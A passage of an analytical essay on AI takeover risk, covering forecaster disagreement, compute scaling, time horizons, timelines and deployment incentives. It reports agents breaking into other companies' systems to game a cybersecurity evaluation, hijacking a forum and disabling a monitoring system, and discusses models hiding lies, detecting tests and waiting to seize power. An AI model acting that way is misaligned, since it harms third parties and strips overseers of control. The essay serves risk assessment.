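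The forecasters disagreed about capability, though the medians don't show it. In the first round, seven of the 21 put feasibility at 35% or lower, and one put it at 5%. They disagreed even more about trillion-dollar damage, with answers ranging from 0.001% to 100%.

The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2023 they gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The two terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith questioned whether that justified so large a gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2070 may therefore be low partly because of the deadline.

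Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the last premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. Still, he accepted that much depends on how people weigh familiar arguments, and that good forecasters may do this better even when their written reasons contain nothing new.

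Skilled forecasters do not all give low numbers. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk at 25% in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*. Its members included Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and ranked tenth on Metaculus's leaderboard at the time.

### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

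Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 short-term tournament questions that resolved by mid-2025, so these results do not show which side to trust. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

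The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left a large and prosperous human population would not count.

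*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the growing response from policymakers and the public rather than the sceptics' arguments.

The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap in risk to other expectations:

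- how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The first of these concerns capability. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups' forecasts of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. This broader category included large falls in population or well-being, and harm from misuse. Even one person's estimate of when AI will far surpass humans can be very uncertain. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence was 2027 to 2195.

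The sceptics' reasons help explain how someone can expect powerful AI and still see little risk of extinction. They thought the world usually changes slowly, that AI would need physical as well as intellectual abilities to do severe damage, and that some people in remote places would be very hard to kill. Many doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, and they expected people to add safeguards after early signs of harm. The concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

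Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a test environment. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic thought such a finding had only a 1% chance of happening. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Questions about progress in many other AI capabilities were weaker cruxes.

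If a panel chosen by the concerned group agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Each group would learn most from seeing its own peers change their minds.

Part of the gap between forecasts may come from how people turn uncertainty into a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one known side and could have stars on up to three others. Someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every possible star puts it at 4/6. Likewise, a forecaster who counts only demonstrated dangers will give a lower estimate than one who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

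### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Some recent estimates are far higher than Carlsmith's original 5% and cover much shorter periods. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and carry a 25% chance of human extinction. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction, so much of the difference between two headline estimates can come from the outcomes they describe.

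The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* measured concern without asking for a single probability of takeover. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half said the risk of losing control of AI, potentially causing a catastrophe, was at or above the level they considered acceptable. That answer depends on both how much risk respondents perceive and how much they will accept.

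In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. They largely agreed about when AGI would arrive, with the middle half of their median dates falling between 2031 and 2036. But the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

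The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, so the narrow range of dates may not hold elsewhere. Definitions of AGI also vary. At the summit, AGI meant a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, while Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. In a group that disagreed more about dates, timelines could explain more of the disagreement about risk than they did at the summit.

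## How well does training compute predict capability?

Training compute is a good predictor of how capability differs between generations of AI models, but a much poorer one within a generation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and found that compute explained 32% of the variation in their scores on a broad test. Compute bears more directly on whether a takeover is feasible than on the other premises, but even that inference takes several steps. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to raise its test scores, and higher scores suggest abilities that could help a system gain power.

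### From compute to training loss

Developers pre-train a language model by making it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. In the usual units, a loss of 2.3 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 10%, because e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the size of a training run. Mertens and colleagues quote a well-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. In simpler notation, it reads:

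L = F + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. F is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers estimate F and the remaining quantities from many training runs. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with more compute can increase N, D or both.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. For illustration, let F be 1.7 and both exponents be 0.3, and let the limited number of parameters add 0.4 to the loss and the limited data add 0.2. Making N and D each ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute and halves both additions, since 10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5.

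| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.3 | 10% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.0 | 14% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.85 | 16% |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second by only 0.15. The loss also depends on how the developer uses the compute. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take as many operations as training the model in the second row, but its loss would be about 2.15 instead of 2.0.

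Compute predicts loss reliably when the rest of the training recipe stays fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) states that the classic scaling laws describe pre-training under controlled recipes. Better data or a better architecture changes the constants in the formula, so the same compute gives a different loss.

### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with engineering or hacking. Tests of particular skills are more informative, but a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it rises along an S-shaped curve as compute grows. Mertens and colleagues analyzed scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. To straighten the curve, they converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and then estimated how the log-odds depended on compute, release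 date and developer.

Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scored 30% would rise to about 49%, and one that scored 90% to about 95%.

These are averages, and individual models differ widely from them. Compute, release date and developer left 47% of the variation in scores unexplained, which the researchers attribute to factors such as fine-tuning, specialisation and experimentation. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. By the same formula, a gap that large is enough for one model to score 60% and another 30% with equal compute.

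Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but this figure measures something different from the 32%. They calculated how much of the top-scoring model's score came from the compute term at the start and end of their study period. The two models were Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 85% with about 5,000 times as much compute. The extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Better algorithms and differences between the companies added about 1.0, and GPT-4.5's low efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3.

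A 5,000-fold increase in training compute outweighs almost every other influence on capability. Compute is much less useful for comparing two models that leading companies train in the same year on similar budgets. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of only 0.47 in log-odds. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a rough outside estimate, although leaving out such estimates did not change the main pattern. The study excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

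Compute may predict the best score that developers can reach better than it predicts the score of any particular model. *Prescriptive Scaling* reports that a larger model can score lower than a smaller one straight after pre-training, but that once developers have refined their models, the best scores rise steadily with compute. This favours using compute to judge feasibility, because Carlsmith's first premise is about what somebody could build, and an average model can fall well short of that.

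### From scores to the abilities a takeover would need

A multiple-choice test does not show whether a system could break into a computer network or run a research programme. METR's "time horizon" is based on tasks closer to such work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time that skilled humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

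To measure a horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

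Time horizon measurements have known weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the trend's doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

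A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the humans compared with the agents have no more background than a new hire. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared models' time horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters would infer from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the ones on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam is criticising extrapolation from a general index of test scores, so the gap does not show that METR's own measurements are wrong by that much. It does suggest that test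 scores predict useful work far less accurately than compute predicts loss. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Nobody knows how long a task a system would have to complete to gain power over people, or how reliably it would have to do so. None of these tests measures whether a system would use its abilities to gain power, and that tendency may or may not vary with compute.

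### Cotra's 2020 model

Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy, which Carlsmith cited in support of his 65%, turned compute into a date. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, describes how it worked:

1. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She used six "biological anchors", comparisons with quantities in nature such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. They gave a wide range of possible requirements, each with a probability.
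2. She forecast how many operations a dollar would buy in each later year.
3. She forecast how much a developer would spend on the most expensive training run.
4. She forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute requirement.
5. For each year, she multiplied spending by operations per dollar and added up the probability of all the requirements that this amount would cover.

Her best guesses were an 8% chance that enough compute would be available by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She put her overall median for transformative AI at 2050, then moved it to 2040 in 2022.

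In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters answered questions close to steps 2, 3 and 4. Hadshar and the institute put those answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirements unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
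| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The chance of having enough compute by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100. Spending made the largest difference. At the rates in the table, spending on the largest training run would grow about a thousandfold over 25 years on Cotra's forecast and about eightfold on the superforecasters'.

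Some of the gap arose because the superforecasters and Cotra were estimating different things. The superforecasters predicted the retail price of chips, for example, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Their forecast of algorithmic progress was for image recognition, where progress may be easier than in AI generally.

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of operations per dollar were already higher than both Cotra and the superforecasters had forecast, though Cotra's forecast was closer. At least one training run had also cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives a largest run of about 3.8 × 10^27 operations for Cotra and 2.5 × 10^25 for the superforecasters. Mertens and colleagues use a rough estimate of about 4 × 10^27 for GPT-4.5. Cotra may have been right partly by luck, since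 by 2022 she had come to think a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely.

The superforecasters probably did not accept the model itself. With their inputs, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. The model's output also depends heavily on the compute requirements in step 1, which the organisers did not ask about. If a much smaller training run would be enough, the model could give an early date even with the superforecasters' inputs.

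### Later timeline models

Epoch AI's Direct Approach replaced the biological anchors with scaling laws. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the approach's default inputs gave a median of 2036. Those inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the views of Epoch's staff. Other modellers kept Cotra's method for the compute requirement but added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two such models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE. Both divide AI research into many tasks and forecast how much more "effective compute" it would take to go from automating 20% of them to all of them.

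Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a training run of 10^26 operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 operations relative to the old algorithms.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the approach to a few parameters. As compute and algorithmic efficiency grow, effective compute rises and AI systems can do a larger share of AI research. The model's median date for 99% automation is about 2032. If current growth rates continue, researchers would produce 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035 as they do now, even without full automation.

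In this model, the date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly automation rises with effective compute. According to METR, the two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how real tasks relate to effective compute. Counting training operations more precisely would not resolve either of them.

Some forecasters have shortened their timelines this year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

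Even one-year forecasts of AI capability are difficult. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she thought this was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor less than three months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

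### Algorithmic progress

Mertens and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates annual efficiency gains of 4, 5 or 20 times, depending on which family of Meta's Llama models the researchers used to estimate the effect of compute. The 95% intervals are 1 to 10 for the lowest estimate and 7 to 50 for the highest.

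Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10^26 operations today. If training becomes four times as efficient each year, it would take about 6 × 10^24 operations in two years. If it becomes twenty times as efficient each year, it would take 2.5 × 10^23. The same number of operations therefore corresponds to more capability each year, which matters for any law that sets a fixed compute threshold.

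The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen most for levels that the best models passed long ago. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute used to train the smallest model from a major developer that scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 over the period. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of close to 8,000.

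Algorithms may now be improving faster than any of these figures indicate, because AI does part of the research. A METR investigation of Anthropic found that capabilities there are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot properly check whether AI is the main cause.

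Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the rate of progress would imply. Suppose growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If the total doubles to four units while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute three, and compute's share falls from a half to a quarter. Given the uncertainties, Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up by roughly two to three times. Since experiments need compute as well as researchers, she estimates that AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by about ten times.

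Compute could still hold this process back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling shows a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet prevented such a speed-up, but does not rule out that it will later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case algorithmic progress would slow if training runs stopped growing.

### Reasoning training, inference and distillation

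After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI argues that this has made total training compute a worse proxy for capability, because compute spent on reasoning training can improve a model far more than the same amount spent on further pre-training. Its main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that Epoch thinks OpenAI built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

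OpenAI has not published the compute figures. o1-high also uses more compute to answer each question, so training alone did not produce the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because Epoch could track one model through training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Both cases come from mathematics and science, where it is easy to check answers and reward correct ones. A separate Epoch analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also found faster progress mainly in mathematics and programming.

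When Epoch made the argument in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The faster rate could not last long because, starting from a tenth of the pre-training total, reasoning training would catch up after a single tenfold increase and could then grow only about as fast as developers' whole compute budgets. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress on METR's tasks, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 update still found exponential progress on tasks with checkable answers, but that does not show whether the pace has slowed.

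Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it think for longer, which uses inference compute, or by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, though its training compute was the same. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ considerably in what they can do, depending on the inference compute and tools their users give them.

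Depending on the counting rules, the training compute total for a finished model may omit much of the computation done by other models that helped train it, or spent on training them. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and much of the compute behind the student's ability goes into training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, and Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models. Developers also train models on text that other models write. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Reinforcement learning often needs a separate reward model to grade answers, and OpenAI's researchers credited such models with helping their system win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

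Epoch still thinks compute is useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear first where developers use the most compute. This is compatible with its criticism, because although developers with small budgets can use these techniques to approach what large models could do a year or two earlier, those with huge budgets can apply all of the techniques to a large model.

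### How far developers have met the first premise

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

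The horizon may be much longer for software that is easy to check, if users set up the model well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated it at between one month and several years as of March 2026, assuming the AI's budget for computing and experiments is about what a human would cost. One piece of evidence was a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. AI systems had already won gold at the 2025 mathematics Olympiad.

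Models are further behind on work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

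Under Carlsmith's definition, an APS system does not have to outperform the best humans at everything, only at some set of tasks that bring significant power. METR compared models with skilled professionals, not the best in the world, and its tasks reveal little about strategic awareness. Current systems may therefore fall short of the definition, but Carlsmith's premise sets a deadline of 2070. A forecaster who keeps his 65% estimate must now believe there is about a one-in-three chance that AI will stay below this bar for more than four decades.

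## Does compute tell us whether agentic systems are built, deployed and able to take control?

Even if developers can build APS systems, a takeover also requires that they have reasons to do so, that somebody deploys misaligned ones, and that those systems gain more power than people can take back. Training compute affects what agents cost and what they can do, but it is weak evidence about all three conditions. Computing hardware could also matter a great deal in a struggle for control, but what would matter is how many chips the systems can run on, which may be far more or far fewer than were used to train any one model.

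### Why developers build agents

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build APS systems, mainly because they would be useful. He would take substantial comfort from learning that other systems could do the same work equally well. Even a system that only answers questions can benefit from planning, since it has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Strategic awareness also helps. A system negotiating with suppliers will do better if it understands what they want and what they could do if talks fail.

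Carlsmith gives two other reasons: one general planner may be the most efficient way to automate many jobs, and planning may emerge unintentionally. Both depend on how developers train AI. Many useful tasks have little training data, which favours systems that can learn a new task from a few examples. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to stop a system from learning about its own situation. Even if developers removed everything they considered sensitive, a sophisticated system might infer it from the remaining text.

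The alternative to agentic systems is an economy of specialised tools, and K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* develops a version of this idea. A company might use one program to translate contracts and another to forecast sales, while its managers decide what to do with the results. Buyers who worry about power-seeking would have a reason to prefer such tools, and the managers would act as a check. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but expects pressure to automate the managers' part too. For example, if software drafts a bid in a minute and a manager takes a day to approve it, the manager causes nearly all of the delay.

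By 2026, companies were selling general-purpose agents and relying on them for their own work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models have gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His company sells these models, but outside evidence is consistent with his account. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, in its investigation of Anthropic, tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to help from AI.

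This is strong evidence that developers have an incentive to build systems that plan. It is weaker evidence about APS systems, because a coding agent can be very useful without knowing much about how to gain power over people. Programming is also unusually easy to check, and none of the leading models that Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard it expects of employees. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 80% in 2021 still has good reason to raise that estimate now, because Carlsmith's main doubt was whether important tasks would require agents.

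### Training costs and long tasks

Training compute affects these incentives partly through cost, because expensive training gives a developer a reason to sell agents. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. A company that keeps $5 a month from each chatbot subscriber needs about 17 million subscribers for a year to recover the money. If it keeps $200 a month from each agent that does part of an employee's job, it needs about 420,000 agents in use for a year.

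The number of operations in a training run is a poor guide to its cost, because the price of computation keeps falling. If the price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra's 2020 model forecast, the same run costs a quarter as much after five years. That price also excludes salaries and failed experiments. Compute and agents also influence each other, since companies pay for enormous training runs partly because they already expect to sell agents.

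Developers can also direct training at long tasks. Two companies could each use 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, one rewarding its model for correct answers to short mathematics problems and the other for finishing programming projects that would take a person a week. The second model would probably be the better agent, but the two totals would be identical. New York's legal definition counts reinforcement learning towards the total, whatever the task.

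Across the industry, the length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown along with compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. They derive that the growth rates of compute and the time horizon must be proportional, because both rates were constant from 2019 to 2025. If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that used to double every six months would then take a year. Longer horizons make agents more useful, so a forecast of compute can inform a forecast of the incentives to build and deploy them, but only through compute's effect on capability.

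The effect of training is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, the scores of reasoning models jumped and then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at around the same time, so the trend does not show how much each contributed.

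Compute would be most informative about incentives if planning emerged by accident once training reached a certain scale. That possibility matters less now that developers deliberately train models to plan.

### Why somebody might deploy a misaligned system

In Carlsmith's account, a decision to deploy depends on how likely the decision-makers think it is that the system is aligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case. Suppose a company believes that its new agent has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. It expects to earn $10 billion if the agent is safe and to lose $50 billion, which is everything it has, if the agent is not. Its expected gain in billions of dollars is

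0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7

so it deploys the agent. But if a misaligned agent would do $1 trillion of damage to the world, the same sum for everyone together is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

The company is acting rationally given its own goals, and nobody has deceived it. Bankruptcy limits how much it can lose, so most of the damage would fall on other people.

Competition could make AI developers less careful. Alignment work delays products, and a developer that fears losing its lead may accept more risk, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, yet regulation, liability and market forces have kept their safety standards from collapsing.

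The number of developers also matters. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If they all use the same methods, and those methods either work for everyone or fail for everyone, the chance is still 5%. The true figure is probably between these two. Carlsmith worries that developers who spend the least on alignment could increase their systems' capabilities fastest, although he notes that responsible developers may have more money and talent.

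Training compute has some bearing on this number because the expense of a large training run limits who can carry one out. But as computation gets cheaper, more organisations can afford a run of any given size. Deploying a model also takes much less compute than training it. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, gets the benefit of the training without doing any, so training compute does not show who has a copy.

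Developers may also fail to notice that a system is misaligned, either because their tests don't include the situation that would lead it to seek power or because it recognises that it is being tested. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term objectives might behave well for a long time after deployment and try to gain power only when its chances of success improve, for instance after other misaligned systems have disrupted society.

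Warning signs should make people more careful, but they can be misleading. If developers punish a system for every lie they catch, it may learn to tell only the lies they miss. Visible incidents can then become rarer because systems are better at avoiding detection, even though their alignment hasn't improved. A year without incidents would be reassuring only if developers had good reason to think they would have noticed one.

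A system can also affect the outside world before anyone decides to release it. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment" and gives the example of a system that breaks out of its training environment.

### The incidents and delays of 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a similar incident in the summer. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Modal Labs in an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This resembles Carlsmith's example of a system that hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, which he would count as misaligned power-seeking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

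More cases emerged in the autumn. Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later in September, the company published six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four that involved financial, medical and government data. It classed two of these as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). That month it also disclosed that agents had disabled an internal system for monitoring misbehaviour (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*).

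These disclosures cannot show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and did not give the total number of agent runs. None of the cases came close to the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's premise, and some may have had causes other than a flaw in the agents' objectives. The disclosures do show that serious faults can go unnoticed for months at one of the best-funded developers. Even someone who knew each model's exact training compute could not have predicted how long OpenAI would take to find the problem, or whether it would tell the public.

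Whether developers slow down after such incidents depends partly on what they expect their competitors to do. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In this simplified version, the first number in each cell is the benefit to company A and the second is the benefit to company B:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

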